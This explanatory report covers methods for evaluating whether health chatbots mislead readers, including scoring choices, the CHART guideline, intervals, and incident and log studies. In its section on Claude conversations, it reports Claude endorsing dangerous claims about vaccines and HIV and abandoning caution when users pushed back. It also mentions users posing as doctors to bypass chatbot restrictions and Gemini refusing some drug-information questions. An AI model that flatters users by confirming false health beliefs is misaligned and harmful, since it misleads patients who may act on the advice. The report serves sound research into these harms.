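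Journalists can also present a result about people as one about answers. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) drew partly on the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people often failed to pick out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The article explains that many people don't know how to use a chatbot's knowledge effectively, but a reader who saw only the headline would think the trial had mainly found bad advice.

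### One combined score or separate scores?

A hospital that wants to recommend a chatbot to its patients has to choose one, and a single score would make that easy. The difficulty is deciding how much each kind of failure should count. Suppose researchers test two invented systems. They measure the percentage of answers with a false claim, and they measure distortion as defined earlier, the change in readers' average error minus the change in a comparison group. They then combine the two into a penalty:

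penalty = w × (percentage of answers with a false claim) + (1 − w) × distortion

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and a lower penalty is better.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false claim | 4% | 10% |
| Distortion (people in every 100) | 6 | 2 |
| Penalty with equal weights (*w* = 0.5) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Penalty with more weight on readers (*w* = 0.25) | 5.5 | 4.0 |

System A ranks higher when false claims and distortion have equal weight, and System B ranks higher when distortion counts three times as much. They tie when *w* is 0.4. Both rankings are reasonable, since someone who worries about rare, dangerous falsehoods might prefer A, while someone who cares most about what the average patient believes might prefer B. More data would make the four measurements more precise but couldn't settle that disagreement.

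Equal weights can favor one system or the other, depending on the units. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims and every faulty answer has exactly one false claim. The share of claims that are false is then 0.2% for A and 0.5% for B. If the researchers put those figures into the formula instead, still with equal weights, A's penalty is 3.1 and B's is 1.25. B now wins easily, though neither system has changed, because the figures for false claims are much smaller and hardly affect the penalty.

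A combined score can also hide harm. Suppose the developer of System A shortens its answers. The share with a false claim falls from 4% to 1%, but the answers lose some important warnings, and distortion rises from 6 to 8. With equal weights, the penalty falls from 5.0 to 4.5. The developer could announce an improvement even though readers' understanding is now worse.

Improving one content score can also worsen another. According to *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of chatbots' answers about straightening teeth, one study found that adding information could make answers harder to read. The review recommends treating readability as a separate quality, not as a sign of clinical reliability. Yang, Ko and Woo found six qualities in use across their 71 studies: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity,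 safety and consistency. They doubt that a single universal standard could cover health care adequately. All six are raters' judgements of answers, so a study that reported each one separately would still not have measured what readers believed afterwards.

The best argument for a combined score is that people who have to choose a system will weigh the results anyway. If researchers publish only a list of separate scores, a hospital manager may pick the system with the fewest false claims simply because that number comes first. Researchers can therefore reasonably add a combined score to the separate ones, if they also publish the weights and the point at which the ranking reverses. For the two invented systems, a manager would only need to decide whether false claims deserve more or less than 40% of the weight. If one system does better on both measures, no weights are necessary.

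Within a single score, researchers also have to choose how severe an error must be to count. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* tested five chatbots on 30 questions about mouth ulcers, and reviewers found 16 of the 150 answers potentially unsafe. With all 16 included, there was no sign of a difference between the chatbots (p = 0.565). With the five minor ones excluded, the evidence for a difference was much stronger, but still short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.078). Researchers should therefore decide before the test which errors count, and publish the number at each level of severity so that others can apply a different cutoff.

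### What a report should contain, and what CHART requires

The main guideline for this research is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. An international group wrote it after reviewing 137 early studies of health advice from chatbots. The group included doctors, statisticians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients. Fewer than 40% of the studies reported key details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts (the questions and instructions given to the chatbot). The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) contains the checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. A longer companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), explains each one.

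The table lists what a reader needs to compare results about answers with results about people. The middle column is an invented example based on 200 answers.

| What to report | Example | Does CHART require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | System A, version 2.1, free website, London, 4–6 May 2026 | Yes |
| Source of prompts | Patients' questions to a helpline, chosen at random | Yes, with the full prompts |
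| False-claim rate | 12 of 200 answers (6%) contained a false claim | Partly: researchers choose the measure |
| Severity | 3 of the 12 could have caused serious harm | Partly: no fixed scale |
| Omission rating | 36 of 200 answers (18%) lacked information that could change a decision | No separate item |
| Change in belief error against a comparison group | Error rose by 3 in 100 more than among people who read search results | No |
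| Over-reliance | People followed 40% of the wrong answers | No |
| Intervals | 95% interval for the false-claim rate: 3% to 10% | Only in the companion paper |
| Rater agreement | Two doctors, kappa 0.70 (0.55 to 0.85) | Only as a suggestion |

CHART is strongest on the first two rows. Researchers have to report the model version, the date and place of the test, how they accessed the model, who wrote the prompts and whether each prompt began a new chat. They also have to publish the chatbot's answers, so that others can recheck them with a different definition of "false" or "misleading".

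Such details matter because a company may offer several versions of a chatbot and change them without notice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, therefore compared chatbot products under recorded settings, not just the underlying models. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* warns against treating its results as permanent rankings of the models or as evidence about patients. Both studies followed CHART.

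The guideline is much less specific about results. Researchers must say what they compared the answers with, how they measured agreement with that standard and how the wrong answers differed from it. The companion paper adds that they should at least summarise the frequency, type and size of errors. But it recommends no particular measure, so two studies can both comply even if one reports the share of false claims and the other the share of faulty answers.

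CHART also groups failures that need separate counts. One subitem covers "potentially harmful, biased, or misleading responses", and the companion paper defines misleading to include both inaccurate information and answers that users could misinterpret. Researchers could therefore satisfy this subitem with a single percentage for misleading answers, which would not separate false statements from true ones that create a wrong impression. Researchers still combine the two, as in the study of wrist injuries that counted answers with an "inaccurate or misleading" statement. Splitting the subitem in two and adding one for omissions would be a small change.

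CHART mostly doesn't cover studies of readers. The checklist does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time. The CHART group plans versions for other kinds of study and, until then, encourages researchers to use the checklist with CONSORT for trials and STROBE for observational studies. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management*, a review of chatbots for people in pain, also mentions two 2020 guidelines for trials that involve AI, SPIRIT-AI for the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI for its results. These two guidelines cover how to report a trial whatever it measured, so they don't require researchers to measure belief error or over-reliance.

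As a result, scores for answers and scores for readers usually appear in different papers and cover different answers. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, the study of nerve damage from diabetes, says that it did not examine patients' comprehension. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* used CHART for questions about hand, foot and mouth disease and chose five outcomes (safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality and readability), all of which evaluators can score from the text. The guidelines could usefully require trials with readers to publish the answers that participants saw and score those same answers for false claims and omissions.

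A completed checklist does not guarantee a good study. In *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, from a study of 450 responses by five chatbots, the researchers marked the reference standard item as not applicable because they had none. They also marked patient involvement and a study protocol as not applicable, and recorded that they had repeated no queries. These disclosures are honest and help readers, and they are what the CHART group intended, since it describes CHART as a reporting guideline, not a tool for judging quality.

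The group's own example, in the companion paper, also leaves readers with questions. In an imaginary study, a chatbot gives correct advice in 58 of 60 cases of appendicitis. The result has no interval, although the group says elsewhere in the paper that researchers should always include one. The example also counts answers that make no decision as "incorrect", so "I can't tell, go to hospital" would get the same mark as advice against a necessary operation. The group points out that its examples illustrate how to fill in the form and are not models of good method.

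### Intervals for repeated answers and ratings

An interval gives a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. It is especially important when the result is zero. In the study of wrist injuries, none of ChatGPT 5.5's 11 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Because there were so few answers, the 95% interval for the share containing such a statement runs from 0% to about 28%.

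Ordinary formulas for intervals assume that every answer is independent of the others, but answers to the same question tend to share the same mistakes. Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 30 questions ten times each, and 10% of the 300 answers contain a false claim. If a model wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may repeat the error in all ten answers about that drug. The ten answers then give little more information than one. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers the sample is worth:

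effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *m* is the number per question. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if the answers to each question are always all correct or all incorrect. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The usual formula gives an interval of 6.6% to 13.4%, but the corrected formula gives about 2% to 18%.

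Researchers can also get a suitable interval by resampling. They draw 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keep all ten answers to each. They calculate the error rate, repeat the process thousands of times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual answers instead of whole questions would make the interval too narrow again.

Asking each question several times is still worthwhile because it shows how much one chatbot's answers vary. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* put every question to each chatbot three times, and Gemini refused some questions once, some twice and some all three times. A study with one answer per question would have missed this variation. Researchers also need to say whether refusals count as failures, because leaving them out can make a chatbot that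 answers only the easy questions look very accurate.

The same problem affects ratings by readers. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 115 people each judged five pieces of inaccurate advice. The 575 judgements may not be independent, because someone who believes one bad answer may be more likely to believe the next. The survey also used only five inaccurate answers, and some fooled far more people than others. Recruiting another thousand people would give a more precise average for those five answers but little information about how people would respond to a sixth. So the analysis should allow for differences between people and between answers, for example with a statistical model that has a separate term for each.

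Giving two chatbots the same questions can make them easier to compare, because the difficulty of the questions affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The study of mouth ulcers used a statistical test designed for such matched answers. An analysis that treated the answers as unrelated could miss a real difference.

Differences between raters can also distort a comparison. If a strict doctor scores all of System A's answers and a lenient one scores all of System B's, B may look better even if the two are equally good, and an ordinary interval will not reveal the problem. It is better for each doctor to score answers from both systems without knowing which is which. Researchers can then report how closely the doctors agree, with an interval. In the study of mouth ulcers, kappa for safety was 0.855, with an interval of 0.745 to 0.933. According to the paper, this describes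 how consistent the raters were and doesn't establish that their scores measured the right thing.

When a model judges the answers, thousands of ratings can produce a very narrow interval, but the result still depends on which model is used. Liu and colleagues rewrote some patients' questions with plenty of detail and others with little, then had several models judge the same answers. Answers to the less detailed questions recommended seeing a doctor more often according to one judge's ratings and less often according to another's, and both differences were statistically significant.

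## What can be learned from real conversations and reported harm?

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the patient's physicians, describes a 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of any water the staff offered. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. He had used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, and his bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has reprinted the physicians' report.

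As he recovered, he explained that after reading that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, he was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, and bought some online.

His physicians think ChatGPT was probably describing uses other than eating, such as cleaning, but they had no access to the conversation. If it told him he could eat bromide, it made a false statement, but if it wrote that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning products, he drew a dangerous conclusion from a true statement. He may also have asked about chemistry without mentioning food.

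The physicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and the answer included bromide. It noted that context matters but included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes it plausible that the man received a true but misleading answer, but it doesn't show what he read, because he may have used a newer version and his earlier messages would have affected the reply. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded to a request for comment by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

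Few of the experiments described so far could have found this problem, because researchers usually chose the questions and participants often imagined an illness instead of worrying about their own. This man asked a question few researchers would have thought of, and he acted on the answer for three months.

Experiments also tend to miss the effects of repeated use. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, with interviews over six months and a four-week diary that eight of them kept. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters, sometimes including self-diagnosis. One participant noticed the change only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots for emotional support every week, so the study can't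 show how common this change is.

### Harm without a record

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) opens with the bromide case and argues that institutions can't see this kind of harm. Doctors record their advice in patients' charts, regulators receive reports of harmful drugs, and the public can see misleading advertisements, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot.

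The user may not notice anything wrong either. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may never connect a late diagnosis months afterwards with that conversation. DeVerna and colleagues expect even less of this harm to be detected among people with poor access to care, who are less likely to see a doctor afterwards.

Their first proposal is to give users a legal right to obtain their own health conversations to show a doctor. ChatGPT already lets users export their history, so the bromide patient may have been able to retrieve his. It's unclear from the case report why his physicians couldn't see it. A legal right would extend this access to other chatbots, but it wouldn't help a patient who had deleted the conversation or was too ill to look for it.

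The second proposal is a system for reporting and investigating harmful exchanges, to which companies would contribute the cases they flag internally. DeVerna and colleagues doubt that companies would willingly report cases against their own interest, so they also want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people use, in every language those systems support. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short of the law.

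Sharing conversations with chatbots reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their symptoms, diagnoses and personal circumstances, and medical privacy rules don't cover mainstream chatbots. Giving researchers and regulators more access creates more places from which these details could leak. DeVerna and colleagues say that any rule must specify who gets access, to what, and with what protection, but they don't work out those terms. Showing one conversation to one doctor gives up much less privacy than putting millions of users' conversations into a research database.

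They also want chatbots to answer health questions only from sources that medical bodies have vetted, and they want lawmakers to extend malpractice liability to chatbots. They cite the German ruling against Google mentioned earlier, but note that it is preliminary and concerned false claims about publishers, not medical harm.

### What incident reports can show

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what designers of a reporting system must decide: which events count, what information a report must contain, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. American systems for reporting aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and health problems after vaccination are precedents.

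A misleading health answer is harder to recognise and report because it may look perfectly good to everyone involved, whereas a crash is obvious and a person who falls ill after a vaccination knows they had one. Someone who read a correct range for a liver test and then skipped an appointment might have nothing to write on a form that asked only "What did the chatbot get wrong?" A better form would ask for the whole conversation, the model version, what the person concluded and what they did next. It would also ask what they had believed beforehand, although people may not remember this accurately after something has gone wrong.

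*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental health harm that users, relatives and friends submitted to an online survey between August 2025 and February 2026. Pairs of raters with clinical experience checked each account for delusional beliefs. The accounts often described such beliefs alongside intensive chatbot use and replies that seemed to confirm the beliefs.

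The survey is useful for deciding what to investigate. But everyone who responded already thought a chatbot was connected with the harm, so the results can't show how often such harm occurs or whether the chatbot caused it. A person who is already becoming delusional may start using a chatbot more.

Reports of harm can rise because more people are using chatbots, even if the answers are not getting worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Reports could therefore have doubled over that period with no change in the risk per user.

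### What people ask

Conversation logs include ordinary exchanges as well as those that end in serious harm. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) built the HealthChat-11K collection from two public datasets of about a million conversations each. They removed toxic and non-English conversations, then used a language model to discard those that weren't about health or were for homework or fiction. This left 11,000 conversations with 25,000 user messages, which the model sorted by medical specialty and by what the user was doing, such as describing a symptom or asking about a treatment.

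About 23% of the messages asking for treatment recommendations contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work for the user's condition. Many of these questions are harmless, because the drug may be a good choice. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them and often disagreed about which ones started from a mistake. One judged 26 to be about an inappropriate treatment and the other judged 28, but they agreed on only 18 of these (kappa of about 0.48).

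Logs also contain information that a test question would leave out. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and could not be changed. A rater who saw only the first question might have approved an answer that would not have helped this user.

Paruchuri and colleagues mainly studied the users' messages, because many of the chatbots' answers were years old. They warn that users who knew their chats would become public may have been more guarded, and that some users pretended to be doctors to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

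### Are the answers safe for the person asking?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, did examine the answers. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's device removed names and other identifying details before the upload. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health.

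A model judge scored each answer from 1 to 7 for safety, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or lower. By this measure, 20.6% of health conversations in Nigeria and 26.3% in Pakistan were high-risk, with India and Brazil in between.

The judge then rescored the answers using a summary of what the user had said in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were now rated unsafe for that user. For instance, advice to fast may suit a healthy adult but endanger someone who mentioned an ulcer weeks earlier.

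The judge's scores are still predictions of harm, and no clinician scored the answers. One of the researchers read a sample and found a concrete fault in all 128 conversations that the judge had marked as high-risk. That is reassuring, but faults are easier to find when the reader already knows the judge's verdict. Telling the judge about a user's illnesses may also have made it more cautious in general. An evaluator could test this by giving the judge other users' summaries and checking whether the scores fell as much.

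Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the high-risk rate rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. But people may have brought more serious questions to the newer models, so this doesn't show that the answers got worse.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

The largest study of this kind, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It covered every subject, not only health. Language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

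One category, *reality distortion potential*, covers conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs. It has four levels, from none to severe. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has common symptoms and suspects a rare disease. If Claude replies that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the level is "none". If it confirms the diagnosis without caveats, the level is "severe".

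| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Which subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | All |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) | All |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | About 5.6% | Health and wellness |
| Signs that any such distortion had occurred | About 0.34% | Health and wellness |

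The two health figures count false beliefs together with other problems, such as letting Claude make a personal decision, so they are not rates of false medical beliefs. The clearest health result is a group of severe cases, for which there is no rate. In these cases, Claude endorsed dangerous claims about subjects such as vaccines and HIV, often dropping its initial caution when the user objected.

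Across all subjects, Claude rarely invented the false information. More often it endorsed what the user already thought, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In those cases the false claim is in the user's message, so a fact-checking program that extracts claims only from the answer would miss it.

In a separate sample of rated chats, users also gave higher ratings than average to conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. This supports DeVerna and colleagues' argument that misled users don't complain, and suggests that a reporting system that relies on users would miss many of these cases.

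### What a log can't show

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", or for accounts of something the user had done. They think 0.048% is probably a lower bound, because many people who act on an answer never return to mention it.

But the figure could also be too high. It amounts to about 720 of the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If the classifier had wrongly flagged signs of belief in 5% of the 7,200, half of the 720 would be mistakes. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

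Even a correct classification doesn't establish what caused a user's belief. Someone who writes "this makes so much sense" may have held the belief for years, and researchers can't tell from the log what they would have believed without Claude.

Most logs contain even less information about the reader. In HealthChat-11K, 55% of conversations consisted of one question and one answer. Only about 1% included a positive reaction, and about 2% included disagreement or a negative reaction. In one conversation, described by Spivey and by Paruchuri and colleagues, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then explained how. Nobody knows whether the parent went ahead with the procedure.

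### Joining logs, follow-up and a comparison group

For *SymptomAI* (2026), researchers collected 13,917 conversations in which people described their own symptoms, and clinicians reviewed the logs together with the diagnoses participants reported. A later diagnosis can show whether the AI was right, but not what the person believed in the meantime.

The hospital trial in China by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a complete design, because it linked chatbot logs to medical records and had a randomly chosen comparison group. It also shows how to handle people who ignore the offer of a chatbot. Only 17% of patients used it, so the average result for everyone offered it understates the effect on users:

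effect on users = difference between the groups ÷ difference in the share who used the chatbot

The offer lowered prescriptions by 4.6 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.17 gives a drop of about 27 points among those who used the chatbot, assuming the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. Doctors thought the patients with access understood their conditions better, but doctors' impressions can't replace a test of what patients believe.

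A study of distorted understanding could add such a test. Researchers might recruit people who are waiting for a liver test result and randomly offer half of them a chatbot. All participants would agree in advance to donate their chatbot conversations and search histories from that period, because some of the comparison group would use a chatbot anyway. A week after the result, and again when the follow-up appointment is due, the researchers would ask everyone whether a normal result rules out serious liver disease. Hospital records would show who attended the appointment. Raters who didn't know the participants' replies would check the conversations for false claims and missing warnings.

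Suppose 60% of the group offered a chatbot use one, compared with 20% of the comparison group, and that 30% of the first group wrongly believe that a normal result rules out disease, compared with 26% of the comparison group. Dividing the 4-point difference in this belief by the 40-point difference in chatbot use (0.4) gives an effect of 10 points among people who used a chatbot because of the offer. The researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference.

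Researchers could then look in the logs for possible reasons people were misled. To measure the effect of a missing warning, they would still have to add the warning to some answers at random, because users whose answers already included it may have asked more careful questions.

Researchers would also have to step in if a participant seemed about to make a dangerous mistake, even though this would spoil the measurement. People with embarrassing conditions might refuse to donate their conversations, and others might ask different questions if they knew someone would read them. A trial of 4,000 people would probably include nobody who replaces table salt with bromide. To find cases like that, doctors would still have to ask patients what they had read, and patients would have to be able to show it to them.
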